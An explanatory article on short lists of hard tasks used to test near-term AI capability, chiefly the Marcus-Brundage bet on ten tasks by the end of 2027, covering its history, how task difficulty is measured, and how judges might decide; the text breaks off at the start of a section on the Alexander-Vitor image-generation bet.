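# Short lists of hard tasks as tests of what AI can do in the near term

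## What is a short list of hard tasks, and who has drawn one up?

People who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing sometimes set the general question aside and name a few hard tasks and a date. When the date comes, each task counts as done or not done. Such a task list is short, usually three to ten entries. The best-known current example is a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left the AI company OpenAI two months earlier after six years there. They published the terms on 30 December 2024, in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* The question is whether AI systems will be able to do the following by that date:

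1. Watch a mainstream film they have not seen before, without reading reviews. They should follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise the film without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters, their motives and how these change.
2. Read new mainstream novels, again without reviews, and reliably answer the same kinds of question, including about things the text leaves unstated but ordinary readers would see.
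3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications. A later amendment set the standard at the length and quality of obituaries in the New York Times.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or from exchanges with a non-expert. Gluing existing libraries together does not count.
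7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre, on the same condition.
10. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary prose, and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer program can check. Mathematicians call this formalisation.

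If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can do seven or fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Brundage breaks even if the chance of AI doing at least eight is about 91% (20,000 divided by 22,000). The odds are much weaker evidence of Marcus's beliefs than of Brundage's, since anyone who put the chance below 91% would be glad to take Marcus's side. The two men later added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both also pledged to donate their full amount whatever happens, so in effect the winner decides where all $22,000 goes.

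A panel of judges acceptable to both men will have broad discretion to decide the outcome. Some tailoring to each task is fine, but ten entirely separate systems, one per task, would not satisfy the terms.

Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as work for human experts, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They do not label the tasks individually, but the order suggests that tasks 1 to 4 form the first group, 5 and 6 the second, and 7 to 10 the third. If so, the first two groups contain only six tasks, so Brundage needs AI to do at least two of the last four to reach the threshold of eight. Even if one of those is formalisation, AI still has to produce a prize-calibre book, a prize-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery.

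### Benchmarks and definitions

A formal benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which testers run the same way on every AI system. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, for example, each item contains an ambiguous pronoun. In one item, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the system has to work out who "they" are. Changing "feared" to "advocated" changes the answer from the councilmen to the demonstrators. In 2016 four systems attempted a set of 60 such items and the best got 58% right, against a pass mark of 90%, according to Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*. Testers can't score "write Oscar-calibre screenplays" this way, because the task has no test items or answer key. A benchmark score can also rise while no task on a list has been done. In April 2026 the top models scored below 1%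 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like puzzles that a system must work out as it plays, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 63%, or 99% with a special harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but added that no AI, as far as he knew, had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks. Marcus is one of the bettors, and the judges have not ruled on any of the tasks.

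A short list of hard tasks also differs from a definition of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, because judges can rule on the tasks without settling what AGI means. The term roughly means an AI system with the breadth of human ability, but people who use it disagree about the details and therefore about whether it has arrived. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports several views. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said his company was 70 to 80% of the way there. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI was already here, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a more formal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus use that definition in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly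 exaggerated* and argue that success on individual tasks, however impressive, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. This is in slight tension with the bet, where Marcus agreed that eight tasks out of ten would be "strong evidence" for the G in AGI. But strong evidence can fall short of proof, and a system might do eight of the tasks and still fail to generalise as Legg and Hutter require.

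### Older lists and single challenges

Dated lists of this kind go back almost to the beginning of the field. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, presenting work he had done jointly with Allen Newell. The journal version is Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints at length:

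- A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

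Simon was extrapolating from programs that already existed. He and Newell, with J. C. Shaw, had written one that found proofs of theorems. Another program played respectable checkers, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music that was interesting, according to a judge Simon trusted. The four predictions were concrete examples of his larger claim that computers were about to move beyond well-structured problems, which have a numerical goal and a known method for reaching it, to the ill-structured ones that people had handled by judgement and intuition.

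These predictions had a deadline but no stake, no judge and no rule for how many had to come true. Only the chess prediction had an obvious test, and a computer passed it about thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem had to be "important" and the music had to please critics, so somebody would have had to decide whether the theorem was important and which critics counted. The Marcus-Brundage bet has the same problem with the terms "Pulitzer-calibre" and "Nobel-calibre".

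Later list-makers borrowed one task from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), he predicted in 2007 that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee. The task is hard because it requires a chain of steps. In a passage quoted by the blog Charcoal Design, Wozniak describes a machine walking to a house, opening the door, taking a wrong turn, going back, finding the kitchen and identifying what might be a coffee machine. He said people do all this without thinking, but only after ten or twenty years of learning.

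Marcus made his own first attempt in 2014, out of irritation with the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should try to pass for human in conversation. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman had just fooled about a third of its judges by posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa who dodged every direct question. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it suggested something between two and four. In a New Yorker post, Marcus instead proposed a "comprehension challenge" in which a program would watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about its content, such as why a character acted as he did. According to Vice's *Forget the Turing Test We Need a Turing Championship*, he also suggested using films and books that nobody had yet summarised on the web, so that a machine could not look up the plot. The "previously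 unseen" film in task 1 and the ban on reading reviews guard against the same shortcut.

Marcus began looking for a single replacement for Turing's test with Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, and the roboticist Manuela Veloso. They soon gave up on a single test, reasoning that intelligence, like athletic ability, has no one measure. In January 2015 about 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, and settled on a competition with multiple events. According to Scientific American, these included the Winograd schemas, a construction task for robots and school science exams. The researchers planned to build the tests but did not predict when a machine would pass them. Marcus added dates when he started arguing with Elon Musk.

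### From two challenges to Musk to the ten tasks

In the spring of 2022 Musk wrote that he would "be surprised if we don't have AGI" by 2029, a remark that The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes in full. The next day Marcus replied with an open letter and a $100,000 wager. The letter, Marcus's *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, ends with five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. He had adapted them from a text that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had written at the request of someone working with Metaculus, a forecasting site, and he ordered them from the easiest for most people to those that need real expertise:

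- watch a film and say accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which extends Wozniak's coffee test;
- reliably construct more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code;
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form suitable for symbolic verification.

Musk would win if AI managed three of the five tasks. Marcus argued that one or two would not be enough because the point was the "general" in artificial general intelligence. In June 2024 he clarified that a single system had to do all three. Other people joined the wager and the pot grew to $500,000, but Musk never answered.

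Musk made a bolder claim in April 2024, saying that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", in remarks reproduced in Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Marcus offered him $1 million against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. A single counterexample is enough to disprove that claim, so this time Marcus needed only examples, not a threshold. A few days later he published two lists of them. One had eleven things that ordinary people do. The other had three that some of the most skilled people manage at least occasionally: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. He conceded that AI might do some of these things by the end of 2025, but he doubted that it would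 do all of them.

The ten tasks come from these lists, with some changes of wording. (Marcus and Brundage date their sources to 2023 and 2024, but the code and proof tasks repeat the 2022 letter word for word.)

| Task in the bet | In the 2022 letter | In the April 2024 lists | What the bet changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Film | Yes | Ordinary people | Merges the two versions; no reviews |
| 2. Novel | Yes | No | Novels must be new and mainstream; no reviews |
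| 3. Biographies and obituaries | No | Ordinary people | Must be brief; later, New York Times standard |
| 4. Video game | No | Ordinary people | Nothing |
| 5. Legal briefs | No | Ordinary people | Nothing in the wording |
| 6. Code | Yes | No | Nothing |
| 7. Books | No | Most skilled people | Little or no human involvement |
| 8. Screenplays | No | Most skilled people | Little or no human involvement |
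| 9. Discoveries | No | Most skilled people | Little or no human involvement |
| 10. Proofs | Yes | No | Later softened |

In April 2024 Marcus listed legal briefs among the things ordinary people do, but they seem to have changed category in the bet, which has only four ordinary tasks and puts briefs fifth. The proof task, task 10, changed after publication. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how it was set up, and the bettors narrowed it after he discussed it with Davis, who originally framed it. The proofs should rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that a limited amount of extra reading can connect to them. To pass, a system would have to convert 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics, which makes the task look much like a small benchmark.

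Marcus's earlier lists held nineteen entries in all. Eight of them did not survive, and the film task appeared twice, which leaves ten. From the 2022 letter the bettors dropped the cook. From the 2024 list of ordinary abilities they dropped these:

- driving in an unfamiliar place;
- driving off-road without maps;
- riding a mountain bike on forest trails;
- cleaning unfamiliar homes;
- making coffee or breakfast in a random kitchen;
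- babysitting;
- looking after an elderly or infirm person.

Marcus and Brundage give two reasons. They did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

Both are sensible reasons for two people trying to agree on a bet, but the cut narrows what completing eight of the ten tasks would show. It removed babysitting and elder care along with driving and cleaning, and much of what makes caring for a child or a frail person hard is knowing what they need. Apart from the film and the video game, the remaining tasks consist of reading and writing, which is what language models do. However, the 2022 rule of three out of five would already have let an AI system win without doing the kitchen task.

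### What the list-makers wanted

Marcus told Musk in 2022 that the term AGI was "pretty vague, and that's not good for either of us". He defined it as an intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said he was happy with that definition. But no one can settle a bet by asking whether a machine is resourceful, so Marcus proposed putting the idea into practical terms, which led to the five tasks.

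A second motive was to hold people to what they say. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's first $100,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, said the money represented the value of getting people who publicly hype AI's near-term prospects to stand by their claims. Marcus's bet with Brundage is friendlier, and Brundage, the optimist, accepted the terms. Marcus and Brundage described it as a contribution to public discussion through concrete predictions. They also separated the forecast from what anyone should hope for. Brundage expects very rapid progress by default and thinks there should be brakes on it, and Marcus worries about rapid progress that outruns work on aligning AI with human values.

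Later forecasts used the ten tasks as a yardstick. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts and how they fared, includes Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. *hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adapts the format by setting low-end and high-end versions of its targets, so that near misses are also recorded. One high-end target is to make, from a one-paragraph prompt, an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play that the writer considers as good as an admired existing game. The writer reports that two AI models, Sol and Fable, agreed that this target had clearly not been met yet.

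On 31 August 2026, Musk made a new prediction that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, offered him another million dollars, got no reply, and pointed again to the ten tasks, which have the same deadline.

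## How hard are the tasks for people?

Marcus and Brundage graded four of their tasks as work for ordinary adults, two as work for experts and four as work for the most proficient people. If the grades follow the order of the list, these are tasks 1 to 4, 5 and 6, and 7 to 10. Marcus's earlier writing suggests a different split. In April 2024 he counted legal briefs as ordinary work, and only books, screenplays and scientific discoveries as work for the most skilled. If the novel task is also ordinary, as its place next to the film task at the easy end of his 2022 letter suggests, there are five ordinary tasks, two expert ones (code and proofs) and three for the most skilled. At least one task must therefore have moved up a grade by December.

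The exact split makes little difference to what Brundage needs, because only seven of the tasks don't require prize-calibre work. A system that does all seven must still produce a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery. If it fails one of the seven, it must produce two of these, and if it fails two, it must produce all three. If it fails three, Brundage loses the bet.

The tasks for ordinary adults are also harder than the label suggests. The amendment to task 3 requires biographies and obituaries to match those in the New York Times, which are written by professional journalists. As for films, a reader who commented on Marcus and Brundage's post described a holiday argument about how much of a Nazi sympathiser Baroness Schraeder, a character in *The Sound of Music*, is meant to be. Several people there had seen the film more than five times and still couldn't answer. Marcus replied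 that he would count "hard to say", with considerations in each direction, as a great answer. That is sensible, but it also means that task 1 should be judged against how well people do on the same questions under the same conditions, rather than against a perfect score. The terms of the bet do not include such a human baseline.

### The objection that no person could pass

Several readers thought the bar was far above human level. One wrote that success at task 7, 8 or 9 would show "substantially MORE capability" than they expected of AGI. Another said that Brundage was betting on AI that is better than 99% of people, and a third raised this to 99.99999%. The objection doesn't depend on that figure, which is a guess, but it would mean that only one person in ten million, or about 800 people alive today, could match the AI.

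To reach eight, a person with one prize-calibre achievement would also need to do all seven tasks that don't require prize-calibre work. These include arguing a legal case in writing, producing 10,000 lines of code without a bug and formalising 20 mathematical papers out of 20, each from a different area. A Nobel-calibre physicist who can also write a Pulitzer-calibre book could skip only one of the seven. Probably nobody who has ever lived could pass. We don't conclude that people lack general intelligence, so it seems odd to require a machine to pass before granting that it has any.

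One reply is that the claims under test were about the best humans. The prize-calibre tasks come from Marcus's answer to Musk, who had said that AI would soon be smarter than any one human. Elite work is a fair test of that claim. Marcus and Brundage say their sources proposed criteria for AGI and for "intelligence on par with leading humans". This reply works better for the 2024 lists than for the bet, because it rests on Musk's claim and the bet was with Brundage. But Brundage has no grounds to call the bet unfair, since he agreed to the terms and, according to a note on the post, it tests views he had already stated.

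The other reply is that the bettors agreed only that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality, not that a general system must reach eight. A system that did tasks 1 to 6 and task 10 would lose the bet with a score of seven, yet it would be more versatile than anyone alive. It might even meet Marcus's 2022 definition of AGI, which required resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. I think the replies together answer the charge that the bet is unfair, but they also mean that if Marcus wins, he can't cite the win by itself as proof that AGI has not arrived.

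### Four human standards

"Human-level" can mean at least four different things, and surveys of AI researchers contain an example of each:

- **The average adult.** Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when AI would play a randomly chosen new computer game about as well as a human novice, after less than ten minutes of play.
- **The working expert.** Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.
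- **The best person alive.** Another question from Grace and colleagues was when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets.
- **Humanity as a whole.** They also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. No individual comes close to this, because nobody can do every job.

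The standard changed during Marcus's argument with Musk. Musk said "smarter than any one human", which sounds like a comparison with the best person alive. Marcus took him to mean that AI would do any intellectual work any human can do, which is a comparison with humanity as a whole. These standards differ because a machine could be smarter overall than every individual and still write worse novels than the best novelist.

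The bet combines all four standards. Following a film takes an average adult, writing a legal brief takes a working expert, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery takes one of the best people alive. Because more or less the same system must do eight of the tasks, the bet also compares it with humanity as a whole. A good trial lawyer might manage the film, the novel, the video game, the brief and perhaps the obituary, for a score of four or five. Humanity as a whole would score nine or ten, depending on task 6, since professional programmers also leave bugs in programs of that length.

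Doing a task once is also different from doing it reliably. Marcus described the prize-calibre tasks as things that some of the most skilled people do "at least occasionally", so a novelist who wrote one great book and five poor ones would qualify. But the novel and code tasks both contain the word "reliably". The legal task doesn't, and one reader of the bet complained that a single brief without invented cases could be a fluke.

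The proof task sets the strictest standard, requiring success on all 20 papers. If a system succeeds on each paper with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p^20. A system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would have only about a 36% chance of passing. For an even chance of passing, it would need a nearly 97% chance on each paper.

### Share of people and skilled-human time

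The readers who wrote about 99% of humans measured difficulty by the share of people who can do a task. This measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't separate talent from training. Few people can write a legal brief, mostly because few have studied law. Prizes also distort the measure, because committees award a limited number each year however many good books there are.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, instead measures difficulty by how long a skilled person takes. It collects software tasks with measured or estimated human completion times, runs an AI model on them and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

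p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If β were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and on 20% of tasks four times as long. A horizon of five hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with five hours of work.

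The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR enlarged its task set and changed its testing software in January 2026. Although the models had not changed, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Longer time horizons are harder to measure. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post by a METR employee, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours to 66. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed, not measured, how long they take people. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time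 but only four reliably.

By May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This limit matters for the bet because a prize-calibre book or a major discovery can take years. METR's tasks also all involve software or closely related work, so a 16-hour horizon is weak evidence about novels or films.

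A deeper problem with using time to measure very long tasks is that they may be many short tasks put together. A test of a hundred simple sums might take a child 50 minutes, but it's no harder than doing one sum a hundred times. Planned Obsolescence argues that many software projects lasting months are similar, because a team can split them into pieces that each take a few weeks or less. It also reports a colleague's suggestion to measure the calendar time a large team needs instead of the time one person needs. The two are about the same for METR's existing tasks, but they could quickly diverge for longer ones. A 10,000-line program may split up well, while a mathematician who spends a year stuck on one conjecture may have a task that really is a year long.

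The time that successful people spent on a task also doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Watching a film takes two hours, and nearly everyone gets to the end. A writer can spend five years on a book and not come near a Pulitzer, and another who spends ten years may do no better.

### Forecast dates

Another approach is to ask experts when AI will be able to do a task. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, it emailed researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Each person saw four of 39 tasks, so each task drew about 250 estimates. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do the task. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates. AI Impacts fitted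 a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year at which the average reached 50%.

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Similarly, Marcus and Brundage want the judges of the bet to decide what is technically feasible, so that a system does not fail merely because nobody has tried it on the task.

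The item closest to task 7 is AI writing a novel or short story good enough to reach the New York Times best-seller list. Researchers in the 2016 wave gave this a 50% chance by 2049, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI will write a best-seller by 2049, experts predict* (2018). In the 2023 wave, the estimate was about seven years, or about 2030, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024).

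Much of that shift came between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a period that included ChatGPT's launch. The bestseller forecast moved earlier by more than the forecast for any other task. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the preprint, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. Their trimmed average, which drops the most extreme answers, moved about six years earlier, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 9.7 years.

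A separate survey, run by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, produced a date of 2034. They give 2059 rather than 2049 for the 2016 wave, probably because they combined the individual answers differently. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, so the 2034 figure isn't fully comparable with the others in the series.

Other items from the 2023 wave resemble tasks in the bet, though none is a close match:

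| Task in the bet | Nearest survey item | Year of 50% chance, as forecast in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Video game | Match a novice at a random new game within ten minutes | Close to the bestseller |
| 6. Code | Build a payment-processing website from specifications | 2028 or earlier |
| 7. Books | Write a novel or story good enough for the bestseller list | About 2030 |
| 9. Discoveries | Run a machine-learning study and write a conference-quality paper | About 2042 |
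| 9. Discoveries | Routinely find and prove theorems publishable in top journals | About 2045 |

A bestseller need not be of Pulitzer calibre, and a good conference paper is far below the standard of a Nobel Prize. The researchers would presumably have given later dates for the bet's versions of these tasks.

The researchers were experts in AI, not in forecasting, and their answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. For high-level machine intelligence, people asked to give years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while people asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every occupation, rather than every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by anything except the wording and order of the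 questions.

Even a perfect forecast of when AI will be able to do a task would not measure how hard the task is for people. Writing a bestseller did not become any easier for novelists between 2016 and 2023, but the forecast moved 19 years closer because the researchers changed their view of how far AI was from doing it.

### Money

The price of a task reflects how scarce the required skill is, while the time it takes does not. An hour with a good lawyer costs more than an hour with someone who has watched a film. But price also depends on demand, and nobody can order a Nobel-calibre discovery for a fixed fee.

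Marcus and Brundage limit the AI side to modest costs, for example about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Ten person-weeks is roughly 400 hours, presumably spent adapting the system, since tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement in the writing or research itself. This limit is very generous for an obituary but small for many kinds of scientific research. It also allows AI to pass without being cheaper than a person, whereas AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence requires it to be cheaper.

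### Why human difficulty is a poor guide to AI difficulty

The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to master some tasks that are hard for people before some that are easy. Grace and colleagues list the tasks by forecast date, and playing poker well enough to win the World Series comes before folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. Playing a new video game at novice level is right next to writing a bestselling novel.

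AI has sometimes managed tasks that are hard for people before tasks that are easy for them. Very few people could play chess at Garry Kasparov's level, but Deep Blue beat him in 1997, when no machine could follow the plot of a film. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be solvable by ordinary people without special training, but top models scored below 1% on them in April 2026. Two months earlier, Opus 4.6 was completing about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Much of the gap on the puzzles had closed by September, so a task that is easy for people may not stay hard for AI for long.

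People find a task hard when it takes years of study, a large memory or long concentration. Current AI systems have read far more than any person and don't get tired. How hard a task is for them depends more on whether their training included enough similar examples, and on whether a computer can check their answers, because automatic checking lets them practise on a huge scale. People also use years of everyday experience to understand a new film or work in an unfamiliar kitchen, but don't think of that experience as training, as Wozniak pointed out about making coffee. Forecasters can easily miss this difference, and Matthew Barnett misjudged how hard the competition problems in the MATH dataset would be for AI.

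The order of the ten tasks is a weak guide to the order in which AI will do them. Formalising proofs is slow, specialised work for people, but a program can check every line of the result. There is no such check for whether an AI system laughed at the right moment in a film or understood why a character lied.

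## What counts as passing, and who decides?

Most of the ten tasks require human judgment, and Marcus and Brundage leave the verdict to a panel they must both accept. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. Marcus has said he is not one of them. The published terms don't include the number of judges, a voting rule or a fallback if the two men can't agree on a panel.

With so much discretion, the judges can ignore technicalities. They could pass an AI system that wrote 500 superb obituaries but got one middle name wrong. They could also fail a 10,000-line program that only prints a long poem.

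Judges whom both sides trust are hard to find. Saar Wilf, founder of the analysis company Rootclaim, offers to stake $100,000 on debates judged by a panel both sides accept. He accepted a similar offer from Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, and they had been stuck on choosing judges for a year when the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about the dispute, in a passage reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Peter Miller*. The bettors in a $1,000 bet on the prediction-market site Manifold avoided this problem by choosing three judges in advance, who will review the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026 and vote on whether AI agents did most of the work.

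Another option is to let one of the bettors judge. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who objected to the proof task, has bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI will not be able to write top-quality mathematics papers on its own by 2030. Litt alone decides who wins. The two describe the terms differently. Besiroglu's *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025) specifies number theory and $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt's statement, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), mentions neither and refers instead to a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt also writes that he now expects to lose, which is some evidence that a judge with money at stake can be fair, though Besiroglu had to trust him before he had that evidence.

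### Feasible at a modest cost

The judges of the Marcus-Brundage bet rule on what is feasible, so Brundage can't lose merely because no company saw a market for AI-written obituaries. But the judges may have to decide whether AI could do something it has never done.

They could run the trial themselves, but at the suggested limit of $1 million of computing per task, the whole list would cost $10 million, more than 400 times the $22,000 at stake. They will probably have to rely on small trials and other people's demonstrations, and estimate what a bigger effort would achieve.

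Manifold's *Will an AI system out-perform the Metaculus community prediction before 2026?* had a rule for the same problem. If nobody had published a result either way, the market would settle at its creator's estimate of the chance that an existing system could do it, given four months of one engineer's time. A market can settle at 60%, but judges who think a system would probably succeed at a task still have to say yes or no, and the terms of the bet don't specify how sure they must be.

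The cost limit rules out a screenplay that takes $100 million of computing to write. Marcus and Brundage don't specify whether the limit includes the cost of training the underlying model, but presumably it doesn't, since training a leading system costs far more than $1 million. The figures are only examples, so a success that cost $1.2 million might still count.

Judges who rely on published demonstrations will often lack the information to apply the limit. Google reported that an AI agent had built an operating system for $916.92, using 2.6 billion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). But it released neither the code nor the agent's logs, so outsiders couldn't tell how good the result was or whether the agent had copied existing code. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology still credits Google for reporting the cost, which many of the evaluations it had surveyed earlier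 left out.

### One system or several

Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring because people also need to have seen films before they can write a good screenplay. One reader suggested that a specialised system such as AlphaFold might manage task 9, because its developers had just won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures. But AlphaFold can't write an obituary or play a video game, so it's the kind of single-purpose system the rule is meant to exclude.

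The rule is less clear about cases between one system and ten. Three systems that each did three tasks would not be ten separate systems, but they would be weaker evidence of generality than one system that did all nine. A single product may also contain several models, and its harness may supply different tools for each task. Marcus and Brundage invite the judges to rule on how general a successful system is, but don't say whether a finding that it isn't very general would cancel the success.

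### One lucky success

The reader who worried about a fluke legal brief thought the bet was open to cherry-picking, and the arithmetic supports this complaint. If an AI system invents a case in nine briefs out of ten, it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of producing at least one brief with no invented cases in 20 attempts. The cost limit doesn't help much, because $1 million of computing pays for a huge number of briefs.

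If a lawyer reads 20 drafts of a brief and picks one to submit, the lawyer has done part of the work, whereas a system that checks its own drafts against a legal database and submits only the one that passes has done the task itself. Only tasks 7 to 9 explicitly limit human involvement, and the ten person-weeks allowed for each task would leave plenty of time for reading drafts. The judges could mostly avoid this problem by choosing the cases themselves, asking for several briefs, and grading all of them.

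### Twenty papers out of twenty

Task 10 originally required a system to formalise "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. A single failure would have refuted a claim of success, but no judge could test the whole literature. The amended version requires only 20 papers, all of which must be formalised correctly.

Marcus and Brundage call the change a softening or clarification. It is softer in one respect, because it restricts the test to papers whose background results are already formalised or nearly so. (The terms allow N pages of extra reading, with N still to be announced.) But a perfect score is a severe requirement. The table shows a system's chance of achieving one, and its chance of passing if the bettors allowed one mistake, assuming one attempt per paper and the same independent chance of success on each.

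| Chance of success on each paper | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Chance of at least 19 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 7% |
| 90% | 12% | 39% |
| 95% | 36% | 74% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |

Even a system that is right 99% of the time would fail almost one in five tests that require it to get all 20 papers right. For the same average accuracy, uneven ability lowers the chance of passing. A system that always succeeds on 18 of the papers and has a 50% chance on each of the other two is right 95% of the time on average, but it passes only 25% of the time, compared with 36% for a system that has a 95% chance on every paper. Drawing the papers from different areas makes this unevenness more likely to show.

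Passing would also prove less than it may seem to. A system with an 86% chance of formalising each paper correctly would get all 20 right about 5% of the time, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. A perfect score therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system's true success rate is above about 86%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 99% would require about 300 papers formalised without a mistake.

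The terms don't limit the number of attempts, and retries would change all of these numbers. If a system with a 95% chance per attempt could recognise its failures and retry each failed paper once, its chance of a perfect score would rise from 36% to 95%. Retrying seems reasonable for formalisation, because the system can use a checking program to find out whether its proof is valid, without any human help.

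But the program doesn't check whether the system has translated the theorem correctly. A flawless proof of a slightly different theorem passes, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the paper. The checker can have faults too. Lean, the most popular program of this kind, lets users run almost any code while it turns their text into a checkable proof, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*. Although this task has the most exact pass criterion on the list, a careful judge would still read the statements and rerun the checks independently.

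### The bet between Scott Alexander and Vitor

The disputed verdict on a smaller bet, about AI-generated pictures, is unusually well documented. In June 2022, OpenAI's new image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts correctly. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the elements but muddled the arrangement. He expected a few months of research to fix such problems. Vitor, a commenter on his blog, replied that truly solving them would be as hard as building general AI.

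They bet $100 on five prompts, which Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* lists in full:

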